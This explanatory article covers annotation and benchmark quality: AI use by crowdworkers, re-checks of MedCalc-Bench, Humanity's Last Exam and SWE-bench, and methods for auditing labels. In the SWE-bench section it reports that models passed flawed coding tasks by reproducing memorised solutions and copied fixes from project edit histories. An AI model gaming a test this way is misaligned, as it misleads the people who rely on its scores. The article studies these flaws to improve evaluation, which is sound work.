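*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns against treating all AI use as cheating, and suggests that researchers ask whether they need data that represent human behaviour or opinions, and whether the variety of those opinions matters. The summaries that the study's classifier attributed to AI kept more of the essential terms than the human ones (40% compared with 31%), but were much more alike. AI use would have helped a team that wanted good summaries, but it would have ruined the 2019 study that first used the task, which examined how information gets lost when people summarise.

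Researchers' opinions vary similarly. Of the 120 who told Velutharambath and colleagues when AI use would be acceptable, 61 described situations in which some help was fine, most often with grammar and wording. Only 14 said AI use was never acceptable. Others would allow it for factual tasks or to help people not writing in their first language.

In grading, whether AI help is a problem depends more on what the label is for than on the task. An annotator who checks a date with a chatbot may well produce a more accurate label, which is useful if the label is only needed to establish whether an answer was right. That label is less suitable for testing a model judge, because the judge and the chatbot may make the same mistake. It also can't count as an independent vote on a panel. A chatbot's label doesn't show which reply people prefer or find appropriately warm.

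Allowing some AI use can also make it easier to track. A project could let annotators use AI to polish a critique or look up a fact, and ask them to record when they did. It would have to give examples of allowed uses in its instructions and not penalize annotators for admitting AI use. Some would still hide it, but the project could compare labels made with and without declared help, and exclude those made with declared help when it tests a model judge.

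## What re-checking finished datasets has found

Once a dataset is public, anyone can check whether its labels are right, even though it is often impossible to find out whether a person or a chatbot made them. In a re-check, independent reviewers work out the answers for themselves and count the published labels that are wrong. This gives more direct evidence of whether labels are right than agreement between annotators does. It requires items whose answers can be established, so the best examples come from medicine, science and programming, and there is much less evidence for qualities such as warmth or helpfulness.

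What the count shows depends on how the reviewers chose the items. Suppose they check 200 random items from a dataset of 1,000 and find 30 wrong labels. The dataset's error rate is then probably between 10% and 20%. Now suppose they instead check 100 items that a program flagged as suspicious, and find 60 wrong labels. At least 6% of the dataset is then wrong, but the 900 unchecked items could contain no errors or hundreds. The 60% measures how often the program's flags are right, not the dataset's error rate.

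Early re-checks relied on people. For *MMLU-Redux*, annotators checked part of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and looked up each question's original source where they could. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that the share of errors was too large to ignore. Models of the time were poor at repairing the errors, even when given the annotators' notes on the kind of error in each question. More recent projects give models much more of the work.

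### A clinical benchmark that GPT-4 helped to label

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function. Its labels came from a pipeline in which GPT-3.5 matched notes to suitable calculators, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values, and the creators' scripts applied the formulas. The creators also reviewed the 1,047 test cases by hand.

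Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-checked the test cases in three stages:

1. *Audit.* Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the notes, the question, the published label and a record of how the pipeline had produced it. It judged every case in five separate runs, and a label counted as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it.
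2. *Recalculation.* The same model worked out each score from the notes and question alone, again in five runs. It could answer "unknown" if the notes lacked the information. A new label generally needed four matching answers.
3. *Physician review.* Three physicians on the research team calculated the scores for 50 cases, with one physician per case and neither label visible.

The audit flagged 279 labels (26.6%). The recalculation produced new labels for 887 cases, of which 220 differed from the published label by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown". Together, these 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

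Some of the errors are glaring. One patient's notes gave a haemoglobin level but no albumin level, and GPT-4 recorded the haemoglobin value as albumin, which gave a physically impossible albumin concentration. Another question asked for a sodium correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

Ye and colleagues call 27.3% a minimum, because the 160 cases without a new label are difficult and may contain further errors. However, the physicians' answers suggest that some of the flagged labels were fine. All 50 of their cases came from the flagged group, and they agreed with the published label on 10. If that share held for the whole group, the number of real errors in it would be

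0.8 × 286 ≈ 229

or 22% of the test set. Even this may be too high for the flagged group, because the researchers chose the 50 from the cases where the two labels differed most. They also used a looser standard for the physicians. A published score of 4 and a recalculated score of 5 were far enough apart to flag a case, but a label one point away from the physician's small whole-number score counted as correct. Errors among the unflagged cases would raise the total again. Somewhere around a fifth to a quarter seems a reasonable estimate. An earlier clinician review by another team, which Ye and colleagues cite, had recommended removing only 10.3% of the cases.

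Some of the disputed labels aren't clearly wrong. A patient's notes may cover several weeks, and the question may not specify which day to score. Rules also change. Older US guidance on comparing opioid doses multiplies a high methadone dose by 12, while the current guidance uses 4.7, so two careful physicians could give very different answers depending on which rule they applied.

### One model in two stages

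The audit and the recalculation flagged almost the same share of cases, which Ye and colleagues treat as a sanity check, though not as direct validation. The check is weak because Gemini did both jobs. If it consistently misapplied a scoring rule, it could reject a correct label in the audit and then replace it with a wrong one. Repeated runs would not reveal this, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The similar totals also don't show that both stages flagged the same cases.

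The published label could have anchored the auditor, but not the model doing the recalculation, which was not given that label. The similar totals therefore suggest that anchoring did not greatly change the number of labels Gemini rejected.

The physicians' answers are much better evidence. They agreed with 37 of the 50 recalculated labels (74%), compared with 10 of the published ones (20%). The recalculated labels were clearly better on these cases, but about a quarter of them conflicted with a physician's answer. Only one physician answered each case, so some of those conflicts may be due to the physician's mistake.

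This check can't detect errors that GPT-4 and Gemini share. If both misread the notes in the same way, their labels matched and no physician saw the case. Having physicians spend some of their time on a random sample of unflagged cases instead would have given at least a rough estimate of how common such errors are.

### The effect on scores and training

In February 2026, the team tested four leading models on the 887 cases with new labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the published labels, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

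A model that reproduced every recalculated label would match the published labels on only 601 of the 887 cases (68%), because the two sets of labels differ on the other 286. The four models' scores on the published labels were already close to that limit. Up to 7.4 percentage points of the increase could come from the 66 cases where the new label was "unknown", which was never a correct answer under the published labels.

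The higher scores may overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because Gemini produced most of the corrected labels and a model that shares its misreadings is marked correct for them. The scores are good evidence that the published labels understated the models' ability, but a less reliable measure of how often the models were right.

Wrong labels can also damage a model trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding answers that matched a label. One copy used the published labels and the other used recalculated labels for the same training cases. Both started at 28% on the 50 cases that the physicians had labelled. After training, the copy that used the published labels reached 38.4% and the copy that used the recalculated labels reached 51.9%. This gap of 13.5 points overstates the general effect, because the researchers had picked those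 cases for their large disagreements. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 test cases and about one point on three other medical test sets.

MedCalc-Bench's creators began releasing revised versions in November 2025, one of which replaced about 70% of the test cases and annotations. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 62.6% on the original to 80.5% on this revision, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 50.7% to 65.3%. Anthropic did not name the version when it published its own MedCalc-Bench scores in January 2026, but they were closer to Ye and colleagues' results on the original. Sonnet's 18-point difference between versions is larger than most differences between competing models, so a MedCalc-Bench score means little without the version number.

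### How filtering for difficulty concentrates errors

The errors in MedCalc-Bench came from the labelling pipeline, but errors can also accumulate through the way developers select questions. To make a benchmark difficult, they often keep only the questions that current models fail. This can also keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. Models answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, and the key marks them wrong on all 50 others. The filter keeps

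0.1 × 950 + 50 = 145

questions, and 50 of these, or 34%, have a wrong key. The error rate was 5% before filtering. Better models make the problem worse:

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

In practice, models sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, and the filter then removes the question. Human review after filtering can remove others, but reviewers have to be much more careful than with an unfiltered set, and the questions are harder to check.

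Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, is the best-known benchmark built this way. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors submitted questions and the organisers reviewed only those that several leading models failed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this filter. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%.

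The organisers rewarded contributors for questions that beat the models, and a question with a subtle error in its answer key had a good chance of doing so. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and every contributor with an accepted question could become a co-author. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions that had beaten the models, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

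### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used experts and AI tools to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

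The benchmark's creators responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from the standard of proof, rather than from different findings about the same questions.

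Both standards have problems. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors point out that a lone reviewer can miss the evidence for a correct answer. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence that settled the question, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. But a question that only its author can verify is a poor basis for marking anyone else wrong. In the creators' general audits, the question's author also helped resolve disputes, and authors have an obvious interest in defending their own answers.

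The creators estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark. They first audited 200 questions and removed or revised others with similar faults, then audited another 200. A sample of 200 leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. The creators have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending.

A larger re-check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists and language models examined the questions, and experts at Alibaba made the final decisions. *HLE-Verified* accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

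It would be wrong to conclude that only 27% of the benchmark is sound. The team required positive evidence that a question was valid, so "uncertain" often means that nobody could confirm it. Many revisions also corrected only the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The paper's results allow a rough estimate of how many revisions do. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on text questions with a revised wording or answer, and 7.8 points on all text questions. If its scores on the other questions did not change, the revised ones make up about

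7.8 / 29.9 = 26%

of the text questions. The figures for most of the other models give nearly the same result.

One corrected question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question is what share the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, on the grounds that calculations differ slightly between computer chips. In theory the two models assign identical probabilities, so the correct answer is exactly 1.

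Other corrections need more caution. The team sometimes used models to suggest corrections, and the model that drafted them could see earlier models' answers. Experts made the final choice, but the suggestions may have shifted some answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. Higher scores after the corrections are therefore not evidence that the corrections were right.

### Tests that reject working code

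Coding benchmarks use software tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a fault in a real program and has to repair it. Hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI created the 500-task set in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove flawed ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flawed tasks remained. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention. One failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", even if the program worked. Other tests checked for features that nobody had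 asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, and we would expect many flaws in tasks selected that way. It corresponds to about 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the full set. Tasks whose tests accept bad repairs would not have been among the 138, because a model passes them.

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. But a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original solution from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. Every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the solution or exact wording of some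 tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but soon found similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
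- Five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete repairs pass, which may be one reason a model could score 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Copying may be another reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied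 solutions from the projects' edit histories.

### When wrong labels change the ranking

The effect of wrong labels on a score depends on whether models match them. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. Its measured score is

(1 − e) × a + e × m

If models never match a wrong key, the highest possible score is 1 − e. Every model loses the same proportion of its score, so the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same.

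The ranking of models can change if some match more of the wrong answer keys than others. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong. Model A answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and matches none of the wrong keys. Model B answers 92% of the sound questions correctly but matches 40% of the wrong keys. Model B then scores higher, at 86.8% to Model A's 85.5%.

A: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5%

B: 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 86.8%

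The worse model ranks first, possibly because it memorised the published answers or makes the same mistakes as the model that helped to write them.

Such reversals are most likely between strong models, whose true accuracy differs little. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that scores five percentage points higher on the correctly keyed questions falls behind only if its rival's rate of matching the wrong keys is more than 45 points higher. If the model scores only one point higher, a gap of just over nine points is enough to reverse the ranking.

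The results from Zhai and colleagues include both patterns. The table gives four of the seven models' scores on text questions before and after revision.

| | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Corrected questions only, original | Corrected questions only, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
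| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

On the full set, the revision broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. However, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

GPT-5.2 had matched fewer of the original answers to these questions than Gemini or Opus. It is unclear from the scores whether the other two had memorised those answers, made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, or done better on questions whose original answers were acceptable. Comparing the models only on questions where the revision changed the answer, rather than the wording, would narrow this down, but experts would need to have settled the answer keys without seeing any model's answer.

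## Ways to audit a pipeline while it runs

The re-checks in the previous section took place after the datasets were public. A project that checks its labels during annotation can still rewrite a rule, retrain an annotator or stop showing suggestions. Most of the methods below are fairly cheap, but each misses some kinds of error, so the choice of method depends on what has probably gone wrong.

### Test items with known answers

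A project can mix items with known answers into the ordinary work and score each annotator on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for these items. The answer must be certain, because a wrong response to a debatable item is poor evidence of carelessness. The item must also look like the others, or annotators may take care only when they recognise a test.

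In one study comparing disguised and obvious test items, 90 people on Prolific chose the better of two chatbot answers. The disguised items were ordinary comparisons with a clear winner, while the obvious ones contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". With both kinds, annotators who passed every test item did better on the rest of the work than those who failed at least one, but the gap was wider with the disguised items.

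The team used a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, to find its clear comparisons, choosing those on which the model was most certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts then filter the candidates. But this selection favours items that models get right, so an annotator who pastes everything into a chatbot will probably pass.

Easy items also miss annotators who read carefully but defer to the model when they are unsure. The comprehension checks in the MIT experiment *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* had this weakness.

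Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred test items. If the pass mark is 80%, an annotator who is right 70% of the time will pass a 20-item test about 24% of the time, but a 100-item test only about 2% of the time. If passing earns a bonus, annotators may do just enough work to pass. In the paper's mathematical model, this makes extra test items less useful than ordinary statistics suggest.

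*MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, chose its test texts at random instead. The team set aside about 400 texts (5% of the corpus) and had two language experts review the labels. It tested 15 candidates on 100 of these texts, required more than 70% accuracy on both sentiment and emotion, and hired the top three. A random set includes hard texts, so the scores are closer to an annotator's real accuracy, but some of the reference answers will be debatable. As the work went on, the team also told annotators when they had mislabelled a test text. This feedback is good training, but it shows annotators which items are tests.

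### Blind checks on a random sample

An audit sample measures the quality of the labels themselves, rather than the annotators' performance on test items. The project draws finished items at random and has a qualified person label them without seeing the existing labels. Another reviewer then settles any differences, preferably without knowing which label is the original.

A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a share *p* of all labels is wrong, the chance that 100 random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^100. At an error rate of 3% this is

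0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

so at 95% confidence, a project that finds no errors in 100 checks can rule out only error rates above about 3%. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, 300 could still be wrong. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 checks without a single error.

Estimating an error rate precisely takes an even larger sample. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that if 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. A sample of 200 reduces this to 2.75 points. They found few projects that reported an error rate, and none of those that checked only a sample explained why they chose that sample size.

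Project managers often need to know only whether a batch is good enough. Klie and colleagues adapt acceptance sampling from manufacturing to check this. Managers set an error rate they would accept, such as 2%, and one they would reject, such as 5%. In the version that needs the fewest checks, an inspector checks labels one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. The researchers simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, in which 6.4% of sentences contain an error. Inspectors needed about 98 checks on average, compared with 278 for a sample of fixed size. However, the method shows only whether to accept the batch and gives at best a rough idea of its error rate.

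Klie and colleagues' inspectors mark existing labels as correct or incorrect, so they could anchor on them. Blind labelling avoids this but exaggerates the number of errors, because auditors make mistakes too. Suppose that on a pass-or-fail task, the existing labels and the auditor are each wrong on 5% of items, independently of each other. They will differ on

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

or 9.5% of items, nearly twice the true error rate. Settling the differences removes most of this excess, but can't reveal mistakes that the auditor and the annotators share.

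A project that grades several qualities needs enough checks for each one, because a single error rate for all the scores can hide a problem with one of them. Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, had a language model score the prompts in 265 developers' conversations with ChatGPT. The model's specificity scores agreed fairly consistently with human scores, but it systematically underrated how much context the prompts gave.

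### Hiding suggestions from some annotators

A project can measure how much a model's suggestions influence annotators by withholding the suggestions from a randomly chosen group and comparing how often each group's labels match the model's. In the MIT experiment, only the comparison with a control group revealed this influence, because the assisted annotators worked longer and were more confident, which looked like signs of careful work.

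A strong influence can be detected with few labels. In the earlier copying example, suggestions raised agreement with the model from 62% to 92%, a difference that 100 labels in each group would easily reveal. A project would need about 1,400 labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 62% to 67%.

The comparison measures how much the suggestions influence annotators, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because agreement with the model also rises when the suggestions correct people's mistakes. An expert can determine which group was right by blindly labeling a sample of the items on which the groups differ. The unassisted group should be people who haven't seen the model's suggestions before, because annotators may learn how the model applies the codebook and keep applying it the same way. The unassisted group's labels can go into the dataset and are also suitable for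 testing the model.

### Planting wrong suggestions

A more direct test of reviewers is to show them suggestions that the project knows to be wrong. Suppose a project adds 50 of these to 3,000 real suggestions. Reviewers catch 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%, and correct 90 of the real suggestions. If they caught 60% of the real errors too, the number of real errors was originally

90 / 0.6 = 150

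and 150 − 90 = 60 remain, which is 2% of the labels.

This estimate is rough even if its assumptions hold. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, which would leave about 35 to 105 errors uncaught.

It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Beck and colleagues measured catch rates of 82% for misspelt or invented figures and 31% for errors that broke the codebook's rules. At those rates, if a project planted only invented figures and all its real errors broke rules, it would calculate that about 20 errors remained when the true number was about 200.

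The other assumption is that reviewers changed no correct labels. If 20 of the 90 changes replaced a right label with a wrong one, the reviewers corrected only 70 of about 117 errors. That leaves about 47 errors, plus the 20 they introduced, or about 67 in total.

Two recent benchmarks that plant errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers show how to deal with these problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of every paper to count false alarms. It grades its errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and spreads them over three copies of each paper so that no copy has an unnatural number. It still warns that the mix may differ from that of natural errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first 100 planted errors were so basic that the models' scores immediately reached the ceiling. Harder errors were made by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes,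 so that a reviewer had to notice that something important was missing.

The most realistic errors to plant are probably mistakes the model has made before, which a project can collect from its blind checks. The project needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that it can remove them all afterwards. Reviewers who notice a planted error may become more careful for a while, as translators did in an experiment described earlier, and the measured catch rate will then overstate the share of errors they catch in ordinary work.

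### Records of time and edits

Annotation software can easily record how long people take and what they change. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long everyday events last, required crowdworkers to spend at least five seconds on each task. A minimum like this stops people who click without reading, but not those who read and then copy, or who wait out the time.

Edit records are more informative. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model describe small behaviours, such as a raised eyebrow or a pause, in short videos. The 24 trained annotators who reviewed every description accepted 78.2%, corrected 14.6% and deleted 5.9%. Individual annotators' acceptance rates ranged from 66.9% to 91.9%. The team filtered out work with abnormally high acceptance rates and kept the model's original drafts for later audits.

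An acceptance rate can't distinguish good drafts from lax reviewers. If each annotator received a random share of the drafts, though, large differences between annotators would have to come from the people. Where two annotators reviewed the same drafts, they gave the same verdict 77% of the time. If they accepted, corrected and deleted these drafts at the overall rates, they would match on about 64% by chance, so kappa would be only

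(0.77 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.36

This suggests they often disagreed about which drafts were faulty, even though most of them looked closely enough to change something. A project can use such records to decide whose work to check first, but it needs blind labels to find out who was right.

### Dawid-Skene aggregation

If several people label each item, a project can estimate how accurate each of them is without any reference labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. For a pass-or-fail task, it works as follows:

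1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each item.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional labels, separately for items that should pass and items that should fail.
3. Recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving reliable annotators more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and says "pass", while two others are each right 60% of the time and say "fail". If passes and fails are equally common, the first answer favours "pass" by 9 to 1. The other two answers each favour "fail" by 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 together. The combined odds are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, for "pass", although a majority vote would give "fail".

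The method can find annotators who guess, who are too strict, or who regularly confuse two categories. But multiplying the odds is valid only if annotators' mistakes are independent of one another given the correct label.

To see what happens otherwise, suppose five people label each item. Two work honestly and are each right 80% of the time. The other three copy a model that is right 70% of the time. The three copiers always agree, so they decide every majority vote, and the model's labels become the provisional labels. In step 2, the copiers appear to be right 100% of the time and the honest annotators 62% of the time, because that is how often their labels match the model's.

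| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated by Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest annotator | 80% | 62% |
| Each copier | 70% | 100% |
| Final labels | 70% | – |

Further rounds change nothing because the copiers' answers outweigh everyone else's. The project ends up with the model's labels, which are worse than those from either honest annotator alone.

Panels of model judges have a milder form of this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

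9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

On the main dataset, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for judges with independent errors. Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time, though it did slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because the reference labels were majority votes of 100 people, and on most items fewer than 80 agreed. But this can't be the main cause, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80 agreed.

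Choosing different kinds of model doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the highest correlation was between models from Anthropic and Google. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary language models and a different class of judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate models shared errors even more. Accounting for these shared errors made a significant difference disappear in up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems.

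*CARE* (2026), an aggregation method, tries to model shared influences directly, such as a liking for long or formal answers. Peer prediction, described earlier, discounts agreement that a known model's labels can explain. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors with a small set of trusted examples. This seems the safest approach because it doesn't require guessing what causes the errors.

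#### Removing annotators who disagree

Screening out bad annotators can make the problem worse. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* scored crowdworkers with MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene, and repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from each batch until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. The final average of 0.68 is weak evidence of quality because the procedure could not have stopped below 0.6. In the example with three copiers, the same procedure would remove the honest annotators first.

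*Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car features mentioned in adverts, used a model's labels to screen its annotators. The planned rule was to remove only annotators who had low agreement with both the model and their colleagues, but it flagged nobody because few annotators had labelled the same records. The team instead removed two of the 44 annotator accounts for low agreement with the model alone. A manual review of all 30 records from those accounts then confirmed that the annotators had misunderstood the task. For example, one mention of an "Alarm" had been linked to a power socket and a steering wheel. The manual check is essential because a model-based screen can also remove people who are right when the model is wrong.

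### What the model left out

When a model produces a list, such as the errors in a translation or the claims in an article, reviewers can check every entry and still not know what is missing. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) describes a program that lists what fictional characters do and infers their personality traits. For *The Simpsons Movie*, a researcher reviewed 100 random entries and judged 95% of them correct. Rosenbusch notes that this figure doesn't count relevant actions the model failed to list.

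A test on *Pride and Prejudice* shows how large this gap can be. The program produced 1,981 entries when it gave the model sections of about two pages, but only 578 when it gave the model whole chapters. A review of 50 entries from each list found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the extra entries may be duplicates or finer divisions of the same action, but the chapter version probably missed a great deal, and checking its entries could not have revealed the omissions.

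An audit has to start from the source to find omissions. A project can pick passages at random and have someone list everything relevant in them before seeing the model's list. If the person finds 60 relevant actions and the model listed 42 of them, the model found about 70%. Rosenbusch also suggests rerunning the model with different settings, as in the *Pride and Prejudice* test. This takes less work and can expose a problem, but it won't reveal an action that every run misses.

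The edit records of Kang and colleagues have the same limit. They give the shares of drafts that annotators accepted, corrected and deleted, but they don't cover behaviours that the model never described.

### Auditing the codebook

An audit may find many errors without showing what to fix. In November 2026, Tai and Li, in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, proposed a procedure for tracing a model's errors to their source before a project labels all its data:

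1. The model labels a development set that already has reference labels. The researchers look for categories with unusually low F1 scores, or a large gap between precision and recall.
2. They count which categories the model confuses with each other.
3. For each common confusion, someone reads five to ten of the affected documents and decides where the fault lies.
4. The researchers rewrite only the faulty rules in the codebook, one at a time.
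5. They test the new wording on documents they have not used so far.

The third step is the core of the audit:

| What the reviewer finds | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| A clear rule supports the reference label | the model |
| A clear rule supports the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels | the reference labels |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory | the codebook |
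| Only a new decision about the concept could settle the case | the concept itself |

Tai and Li tried this with Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, on a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The model often labelled killings as assassinations when the reference label was "other". The codebook defined an assassination as deliberate targeting, but also included any case where a body was found with bullet wounds. The researchers required the report to indicate deliberate targeting for an assassination, and gave "other" clearer conditions of its own. On 1,045 new documents, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score for riots also rose, although the researchers had not changed that rule.

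The model also did poorly on government attacks on civilians, but here the reviewer found that the reference labels were inconsistent. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels. Rewriting the rule to raise the score would have meant fitting it to those inconsistencies.

The procedure can also reveal rules that a team never wrote down. Trained coders using a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits had reached an alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the codebook's published text reached about 0.43. Tai and Li think the original team had probably settled some cases through training and discussion. A model has only the written rules, so it can't apply such conventions unless someone adds them.

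The audit starts from disagreements, so it can't find mistakes that the model and the reference labels share. The reviewer also sees both labels, which could influence the decision about what is at fault. A higher F1 score shows that the new wording helps the model reproduce the reference labels, but not that the rule is better. The benefit also may not carry over to another model. One revision that Tai and Li designed for Google's Gemma 4 raised Gemma's F1 score in the category concerned by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

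### Selective auditing

When human reviewers see only the items that fall below a confidence threshold, the model's confident mistakes stay in place. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) adds random checks to find these mistakes and uses the results to adjust the threshold as the work proceeds.

In the simplest version, an auditor reviews every label whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. The project team chooses what share of the model's errors may go unreviewed. The threshold rises each time a random check finds an error above it, so the auditor reviews more labels, and falls slightly each time the auditor finds an error below it.

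Suppose a project will let 10% of the model's errors go unreviewed, checks 5% of the confident labels, and uses a step size of 0.01. An error below the threshold lowers it by

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

while an error found by a random check raises it by

0.01 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.17

The second change is much larger because each error found in a 5% sample stands for about 20 errors among the confident labels.

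Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that go unreviewed stays close to the target. The margin is at most

(1 / step size + 1 / share of random checks) / number of model errors

which in this example is 120 divided by the number of errors. The proof doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated or the data to stay the same over time. If the confidence scores are useless, the limit still holds, but people will have to review most of the labels.

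The guarantee is weak for small projects. If the model makes 300 errors in 3,000 labels, the target allows about 30 to go unreviewed, but the margin adds 120 / 300, or 40 percentage points. The project can therefore be sure only that, on average, no more than half of the errors go unreviewed. A variant limits unreviewed errors as a share of all labels. Its margin here is 120 / 3,000, or four percentage points, and it stays useful when errors are rare. Both are worst-case limits, and the results in the paper's experiments were generally much closer to the target.

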